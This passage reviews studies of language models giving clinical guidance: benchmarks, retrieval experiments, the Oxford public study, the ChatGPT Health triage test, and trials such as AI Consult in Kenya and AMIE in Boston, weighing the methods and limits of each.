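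Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on full consultations in *KlinikeBench*, using 333 cases written by clinicians. The model has to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly, but it also asked every required question and took every required action in only 29.4% of cases. On this stricter measure, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 28.8%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24.3%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, 3.9%.

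Small errors add up here, as they do in a decision tree. A typical case has four required questions and five required actions. A model with an independent 90% chance of completing each one would complete all nine only 39% of the time. A model can therefore complete most of the items and still have a low pass rate, although the clinicians considered every item necessary. The clinicians based these requirements on their own judgement, not on a named guideline.

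### Whether supplying the guideline helps

CPGBench has models answer from memory, whereas most proposed systems would use retrieval. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system from 300 NICE guidelines, divided into 10,195 passages. The system searches for both matching words and similar meaning, then uses another model to reorder the results. The right passage was among the top ten results for 99.1% of 7,901 test questions.

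They then compared answers to 70 questions with and without retrieval. The main measure was faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the guideline passages support.

| Model | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 reached 88.3% when it could search only NICE's website, so ordinary web search provided much of the benefit. The scores for answers from memory probably understate what the models knew, because a true statement counts as unfaithful if the passages don't include it.

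Seven NHS clinicians also rated the retrieval system's answers. They gave GPT-4.1 an accuracy score of 98.7%. On average, they considered one in 70 of its answers unsafe, compared with three in 70 for o4-mini. Most of the unsafe answers omitted information, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness doesn't measure omissions, since an answer can be incomplete even if the guideline supports every word.

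Earlier studies cited by Lewis and colleagues also found large gains. With retrieval, GPT-4's correct answers about cancer care rose from 57% to 84%, and a system for hepatitis C guidelines improved from 43% to 99%. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* provides weaker evidence because it compared different models. Gemini 2.5 with guidelines agreed with a tumour board more often than MedGemma, a specialised medical model, did without them.

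The NICE questions were mostly about the content of a guideline, and each needed only one guideline. Applying a guideline to a patient is harder, even when the model is given the right one. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a full guideline and a patient to manage. In one version the model received a complete description of the patient, and in the other it had to ask questions to get the facts.

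| Model | Correct decision, full description | Correct decision, asking questions | Interviews completed in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% | 74.8% |

Formatting failures explain only part of the drop. GPT-5.4 was right in at most 32% of the interviews it completed. As with CPGPrompt, a language model wrote both the decision trees and the patient cases, so some of the reference answers may be wrong, though a check of cases from 500 guidelines found problems in fewer than 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

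These results support using retrieval to supply current text and real sources. They also suggest that a personal protocol depends at least as much on collecting the right facts about the patient. The rule-based systems for cancer also lost accuracy at that step.

### Counting harmful advice and harmful omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures the possible harm from a model's errors, whereas an adherence score treats a forgotten leaflet and a forgotten antibiotic as equal mistakes. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions by how much harm could come from taking or omitting them. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The team reran the benchmark on newer models in 2026.

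For a simple urinary infection, for instance, the model should recommend a urine test and a standard antibiotic, and explain when to seek further help. It would lose points for leaving these out or for suggesting opioids.

The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four retrieval tools made for clinicians. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which matches what the NHS clinicians found with NICE guidelines.

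The clinical retrieval tools had the lowest error rates. Their built-in instructions may be part of the reason, because general models improved when the researchers asked them for complete advice, though they still made more errors. Zhao and colleagues report that Vishwanath and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about general and clinical tools on other medical benchmarks, so the ranking may depend on the task.

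Wu and colleagues also changed details that specialists had judged irrelevant to each case, and every model's performance fell. These results suggest that a protocol for Paul might depend on whether his record mentions an old knee injury, even though it shouldn't.

The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. These omissions could matter more in a tool that patients use alone, because a patient might not add the missing steps.

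In a study by Draelos and colleagues, older models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3) also gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions from patients, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026).

A tool can avoid dangerous omissions by sending everyone to hospital, so a harm score also needs a penalty for false alarms. The company Cortico's triage test, *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, penalizes completely missing a serious case seven times as heavily as escalating a harmless one. A model that escalated every case and named the right danger would score 42.7. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the highest score, 73.5, but its lead over the next four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, is too small to separate them. Reviewers had checked separate batches of cases, but nobody had reviewed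 the 900 in the final test.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 101 US doctors, who wrote plans for cases from the benchmark. Their plans scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but still lower than those of leading models working alone. The doctors often left out appropriate suggestions that GPT-5.4 had given them. Some may have done so deliberately, since the scoring rewards completeness, which busy doctors may not prioritise. But if they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 did. Benchmarks that test models alone don't measure how much of the advice people use, and their scores have also failed to predict how well members of the public do with a chatbot's help.

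## Experiments with the public and tests of consumer products

A patient-facing tool is useful only if ordinary people can get good advice from it and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, which could mean bleeding around the brain.

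Three doctors developed the ten scenarios from NICE summaries of common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

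### Where the right answers got lost

When researchers gave GPT-4o the full text of a scenario, it named at least one relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, it did so in 65.7% of conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of the answers participants then wrote included a relevant condition. The success rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points when participants explained the problem to GPT-4o, and by at least 31 more between its advice and their final answers.

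| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Named during the conversation | Named in the participant's answer | Right level of care, model alone | Right level of care, participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% | 64.7% | Under 44.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% | 48.8% | Under 44.2% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% | 55.5% | Under 44.2% |

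The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (margin of error 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that the control group succeeded in a little under half of cases. They were also more likely to name the most dangerous possible conditions.

The four groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek care. Overall, participants chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. This choice probably matters more for safety than naming the condition, since a hospital can treat someone who arrives in time but is mistaken about what they have. The models working alone were also less reliable at choosing the level of care than at naming the condition.

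GPT-4o's users were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

### What happened in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or in reply to the model's questions. In a conversation about gallstones, the user never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

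Two participants described the brain bleed to GPT-4o similarly, as a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked about that, and CPGPrompt's headache tree checks for it early. GPT-4o could recognise the danger once it had this detail, but didn't ask the first participant for it.

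The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two others, the model built its answer around a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

Participants had trouble recognising good advice. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

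A personal protocol based on health records would avoid some of these problems. If Paul asked about his cholesterol, the software could already have his blood pressure and smoking status. But he would still need to report new symptoms and pick out the most important steps in the plan.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues found that two common, cheaper ways to test these chatbots before giving them to the public would not have predicted the results. They first gave the chatbots 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The chatbots usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbots' help. In several cases, a chatbot scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

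The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the human results. Their answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients and the human participants named relevant conditions in different scenarios.

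This is a problem for other evidence about medical agents, because KlinikeBench and Google's software-only comparison of AMIE's designs both used simulated patients. Such tests can show whether a model asks the right questions of a cooperative patient who has all the facts, but not how it would do with someone who forgets to mention where the pain is.

### Objections to the Oxford study

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now old. Newer models are much better at taking a medical history, as their KlinikeBench scores show. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better too. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

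The participants were also acting, and were paid £2.25 to do so. When a chatbot asks where it hurts, someone with a real stomach ache can feel the answer, while a participant has to find it in the scenario. Someone who is really ill also has a stronger reason to keep asking for help. The control group was acting too, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it may have put the chatbot users at a greater disadvantage because they had to describe the symptoms to the chatbot. Real patients, however, may be frightened or in pain, which could make them worse at explaining their symptoms.

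The comparison also depends on what people would otherwise use. Many in the control group had the NHS website, which is free and written for the public. Chatbots might compare better in countries where people have no such source.

On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The study supports this only for naming conditions with three models from 2024. Chatbot users did as well as other participants at deciding where to go for help.

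### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the consumer product performed triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the person needs. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, entered patient vignettes into ChatGPT Health, without any human users, from 9 to 11 January 2026, just after its launch and months before the wider US release in July.

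The team wrote 30 scenarios across 21 areas of medicine. Each had two versions, one with test results and examination findings and one with only the symptoms and medical history, which made 60 vignettes. Three physicians independently set the correct urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies, and they agreed closely (0.90 out of 1). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct answer.

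| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency. It often told people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home, especially when it had no test results. In those cases, 95% of its answers were too urgent. News reports concentrated on the emergencies, 52% of which it under-triaged.

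### What the 52% measures

The 64 emergency responses in the Ramaswamy study cover only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. The headline figure is therefore an average of 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in the patient's blood was slightly high, a sign of possible respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health mentioned this in at least one explanation, but it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five of its errors on ketoacidosis occurred in the version with test results. It cited the patient's stable readings as reassuring,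 although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency under the guidelines.

The study's 960 responses came from 60 vignettes, so they are not independent cases. Each vignette appeared in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race, gender and access to care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer, such as someone playing down the symptoms. This is a good way to test whether those details affect the advice, but asking about the same asthma attack 16 times reveals little about how ChatGPT Health would handle a heart attack. In the study's peer review file, a reviewer argued that the figure of 960 overstated how thoroughly the team had tested the system, because the variations had hardly affected its answers.

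If the 64 emergency responses were independent, the margin of error on the 52% would be about 12 percentage points either way. The uncertainty is much larger, because the result depends on which emergencies the team chose. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these added cases. Including them lowers the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192 responses). Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the team didn't choose cases to match the mix that users bring.

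The results for vignettes with two acceptable answers are also reassuring. In 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and a blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health gave one of these answers in 382 of 384 responses.

The asthma result is still serious because the error recurred in nearly every version of the case. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that their sample of emergencies was small but argued that these failures were clear and could harm patients. They suggested that the system recognises textbook emergencies but has trouble when the danger depends on how an illness is likely to progress.

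Race and gender had no significant effect in tests that accounted for the repeated vignettes, but there were too few errors to rule out a meaningful difference. In borderline cases, remarks intended to sway the answer raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

### The dispute over the prompt

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was misleading about real use because it did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually develop. The company also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model.

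The study gave ChatGPT Health unusual instructions to use only the information in the message and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues confirmed to reviewers that they had tried no other wording. They argued that real users would provide less complete information, so the product was unlikely to do better in practice. That is plausible given the Oxford results, but a chatbot that can ask questions might recover some of what users leave out.

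In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to test how much the format mattered. They used the original instructions and three alternatives, including versions rewritten in a patient's own style. When a model answered freely, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each converted its advice to one of the four levels, so these two also judged their own answers.

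| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Acceptable advice, all vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's style | One letter | 21% | 84.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |

With the same facts, emergency under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%, while overall accuracy changed much less. The models did worse when they answered in free text, which seems to contradict OpenAI's objection. But the free-text answers counted as under-triage generally advised the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis symptoms, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. None of the four lettered options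 matches this advice, and the scoring treated it as "within 24–48 hours".

An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation "rescues" triage performance, based on a smaller experiment with different cases. In one asthma case from that experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim after testing the original vignettes.

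Format cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original instructions, the six models advised the asthma patient with test results to go to the emergency department in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The comparison isn't exact, because the replication used only the basic version of each vignette, but ChatGPT Health gave the less urgent advice for that version too. Mount Sinai's records suggest the product was running on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may partly explain the difference. The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show whether later updates fixed the problem.

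The correct answer for the asthma patient is also open to dispute. The three Mount Sinai physicians used asthma guidelines and agreed that the patient needed emergency care, but a physician who checked part of the replication disagreed. That physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but the sample is too small to show that the models are safe.

About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A personal health protocol needs such conditional instructions, so a test that accepts only a single letter as the answer is a poor measure of them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations with scripted patient replies, which would let models ask questions while keeping the comparison fair. These would test only the model's part of the conversation,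 so researchers would still need real people to find out whether patients check their ketones and go to hospital when they should.

### Confidence ratings and crisis warnings

Chatbots can sound confident even when they are wrong. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found no reliable relationship between confidence and correctness once they compared answers to the same vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 mental health emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time.

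*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model on Japanese vignettes and found that it repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for warning symptoms, even with settings that made its answers more consistent.

The Mount Sinai team also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner when users described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one case, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also contained test results, which should have made no difference.

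In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The supplementary data suggest they were more erratic than inverted. An alert appeared in 17% of responses for the highest-risk group, 24% for people with active suicidal thoughts but no method in mind, and 6% for those with passive suicidal thoughts. These figures come from only seven scenarios, but whatever the overall pattern, a safety feature that disappears when someone adds a blood test needs fixing.

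Individuals can also find errors in consumer products by testing them. Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other topics, and published the results the day after it launched. Her test cannot measure how often the chatbot gives the public wrong answers or whether people believe them.

### People with real symptoms

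Google has tested having the AI lead the interview, as a possible remedy for the missing information in the Oxford conversations. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a Gemini agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, two followed the questions that doctors learn in training, and two chose their own questions.

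The team counted an agent as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis a participant reported receiving from a health professional. Versions that led the interview were on average 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Those using standard medical questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those choosing their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of leading the interview supports family physician Kenny Lin's view in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots need to get much better at asking about details patients may not realise are relevant.

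The agents' odds of including the right diagnosis were also about 2.6 times those of doctors who read the same conversations. The doctors could not ask their own questions, so this doesn't show that the agents would do better than a doctor in a consultation. When the doctors felt confident in their diagnoses, they and the agents did about equally well.

*SymptomAI* avoids the objection that participants were acting, but it measures only part of what the Oxford study measured. It shows that better questions help an agent suggest the right diagnosis, but not whether users understood the suggestions or went to the right place for care, and it has no group using a search engine. Five suggestions might be harder to choose from than the two or so that Oxford participants received. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, so the accuracy figures leave out most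 people whose symptoms went away without a visit.

Cotte and colleagues, as summarised by Cheng (2026) in 2 Minute Medicine, found that patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using a specialised AI symptom checker. This is encouraging because the study looked at the care people received as well as their intentions. But improvement after using the tool doesn't by itself show that it helped more than a search engine or a call to a nurse would have.

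Experiments with the public and tests of consumer products are rare. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, most of which relied on what people reported about their views and use. In the experiments it covers, participants said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, but researchers mostly did not observe whether they followed the advice or sought care.

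## Trials with patients in real care

In a few studies, researchers have used AI systems with patients receiving ordinary care. The table lists five of these studies, starting with the one whose AI system had the least freedom to make decisions.

| System | What the AI decides | Patients | Comparison | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant for insulin | Nothing beyond a rule the clinician chose | 32 | Usual care, assigned at random | Health (blood sugar) |
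| Diabetes prevention app | Which advice to send, and when | 368 | Human coaching, assigned at random | Health (weight, blood sugar) and exercise |
| AI Consult, Kenya | What to advise a clinician | 9,691 | Clinicians without it, assigned at random | Health (treatment failure) and clinicians' decisions |
| AMIE, Boston | What to ask, and which diagnoses to suggest | 100 | No separate group | Safety stops, accuracy and satisfaction |
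| MedEduChat, Mayo Clinic | How to explain the patient's cancer | 15 | No separate group | Quality as patient education |

### A voice assistant that adjusts insulin

People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin usually need several dose changes before their blood sugar settles. Clinicians tend to adjust the dose at visits three to six months apart, so many patients stay on too little insulin. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could adjust the dose at home. The trial randomly assigned 32 adults from four Stanford clinics to a voice assistant or usual care and followed them for eight weeks.

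Each patient's clinician first chose a starting insulin dose, a target range for morning blood sugar and a rule for changing the dose. The rules came from two American associations of endocrinologists. Every day, the patient told an Amazon smart speaker their latest blood sugar reading and insulin dose, and the software applied the rule and announced the next dose. Under a simple rule, for example, someone on 10 units whose readings stayed above the target for three days might go up to 12, then come down again after a low reading. The AI handled the conversation but did not determine the dose.

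This is close to a personal health protocol, though it covers only one drug.

| Result over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the blood sugar target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in morning blood sugar | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

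The share of patients who reached the target differed by 56 percentage points between the two groups. With so few patients, the margin of error runs from 21 to 91 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but a trial of 16 people over eight weeks would be unlikely to reveal a rare danger. The trial was also too short to show whether patients would keep talking to the speaker every day for years or have fewer complications of diabetes.

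Both groups saw a diabetes clinician 1.3 times on average, so the assistant's advantage came from what happened between visits. A nurse who phoned patients every morning and applied the same rule might have done just as well, though few clinics could afford this. The trial didn't include a group with such a nurse.

### An app in place of a coach

The US Diabetes Prevention Program is a year-long course on diet, exercise and weight loss for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is high but not yet in the diabetic range. The American Diabetes Association recommends referring patients to it, but only 2.4% of eligible US adults have taken part, according to *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024). Courses can be far away or clash with work.

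Their trial compared courses led by human coaches with Sweetch, an app that has no human coach. The app collects data such as steps, sleep, weight, location and calendar entries, and uses them to infer what is stopping the person from exercising or eating better. If the calendar is full, it might suggest a short walk between appointments. It checks whether the person acted on the message and adjusts later ones, a method called reinforcement learning. The app is therefore less constrained than the insulin assistant, but it only chooses messages within a programme whose aims are already set.

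Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, reported the results for 368 adults in Maryland and Pennsylvania. A participant succeeded by staying out of the diabetic range for a year and also doing at least one of the following:

- losing 5% of their weight
- losing 4% and exercising for at least 150 minutes a week
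- lowering their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, by 0.2 percentage points

In the app group, 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), compared with 59 of 185 in the coached group (31.9%).

The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than an acceptable margin. Researchers set the margin before they start. The new treatment counts as non-inferior if the worst difference still reasonably consistent with the data falls within that margin. Here the margin was 15 percentage points. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower than the coaches', and the worst case was 8.2 points lower, so the app counted as non-inferior.

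A margin of 15 points is generous when only 32% of coached participants succeed, because an app could help about half as many people and still be within it. Abusamaan and colleagues calculated the trial's size using a 50% success rate, although they expected the true rate to be between 30% and 40%. The actual result is more reassuring, since in the worst case the app would help about a quarter fewer people than the coaches.

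Non-inferiority also means little unless the established treatment works. Earlier research found that people who complete a coached programme are 58% less likely to develop diabetes. In this trial, the app and the coaches did about equally well, but there was no group without a programme, so the trial cannot show how much either helped. Some participants would probably have met the HbA1c target anyway, since a person's result can vary by 0.2 points from one test to the next.

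More people started the app (93.4%) than the coached course (82.7%), and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that more completed it (63.9% against 50.3%). Completing the course meant attending at least eight sessions in the first six months, while completing the app programme meant using the app in at least eight weeks of that period, which takes less effort. Completing either one also required about nine months of participation. The researchers paused enrolment when no course was due to start within 30 days, which helped the coached group. In ordinary care, people might wait longer and lose interest.

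One randomised trial of one app is limited evidence for AI coaching in general. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review of 11 studies, found no other randomised trial, and its only evidence on chatbots came from two small feasibility studies.

### Advising clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks the diagnosis and treatment. A red alert appears if the model finds something that could be harmful. The model is instructed to follow Kenyan national guidelines. The officer can ignore the advice, and the patient never sees it.

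Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which AI Consult seems to have helped. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. After the tool checked her work, she sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that on any other day she would have missed it.

In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. That study couldn't determine whether patients recovered better, so researchers ran a randomised trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients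 between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% (14 patients) | 0.4% (17 patients) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Newly diagnosed adults who started treatment for it | 17.4% | 23.5% |

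None of these differences is statistically significant. The raw percentage of treatment failures was slightly lower without the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (margin of error 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the proportion of patients in each group varied between clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic.

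The adjusted result is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. If AI Consult prevented one failure in ten, there would be about two fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a difference too small for this trial to detect.

The officers' written work did improve. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated a treatment plan as appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. The figure for diagnoses was similar. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put this finding in its headline. However, the experts could only judge what the officers had written down. Because the tool comments on the notes, it gives officers a reason to write more, and a fuller note can make the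 same care look better.

The improvement also didn't extend to the specific kinds of guideline-based care the researchers counted, such as treating high blood pressure and prescribing the right antibiotics. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but the savings may not cover the cost of building and maintaining the software.

Officers often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the tool's recommendations as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. How officers used the tool may therefore partly explain why patients did not benefit more, as with the US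 doctors who left out GPT-5.4's suggestions. Decision support in older trials also improved care much more than it improved patients' health.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe because independent reviewers did not link any death or hospital admission to it. But they warn that the lack of a difference between the groups doesn't prove that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. Showing that would require a margin fixed in advance, like the one in the diabetes trial, and they had set none for safety. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

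The results may not apply to the patients for whom a personal protocol would be most useful. Most of Penda's patients had infections, and only 136 of the 9,347 in the main analysis were over 55. Two weeks is long enough to see whether a chest infection clears up, but far too short to show the benefits of treating high blood pressure. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so a tool might help more at clinics with lower standards. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, but that would not help much if officers kept ignoring it.

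### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE outperformed doctors in tests with patient actors. In *The Lancet* in October 2026, its developers reported on its use with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The fullest account is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

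One hundred adults with a new complaint chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, suggested possible diagnoses and, for patients who wanted them, listed next steps to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the advice looked harmful. The doctor who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

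The clinic version uses the design from a different AMIE paper, and its published description includes no library of guidelines. The study therefore tests whether an open-ended medical chatbot can work in a clinic, not whether guideline-based plans help patients.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Brodeur and colleagues mention three cases in which the supervisor added or corrected something, such as when AMIE spoke of a past operation as if it were still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports as many as six such cases.

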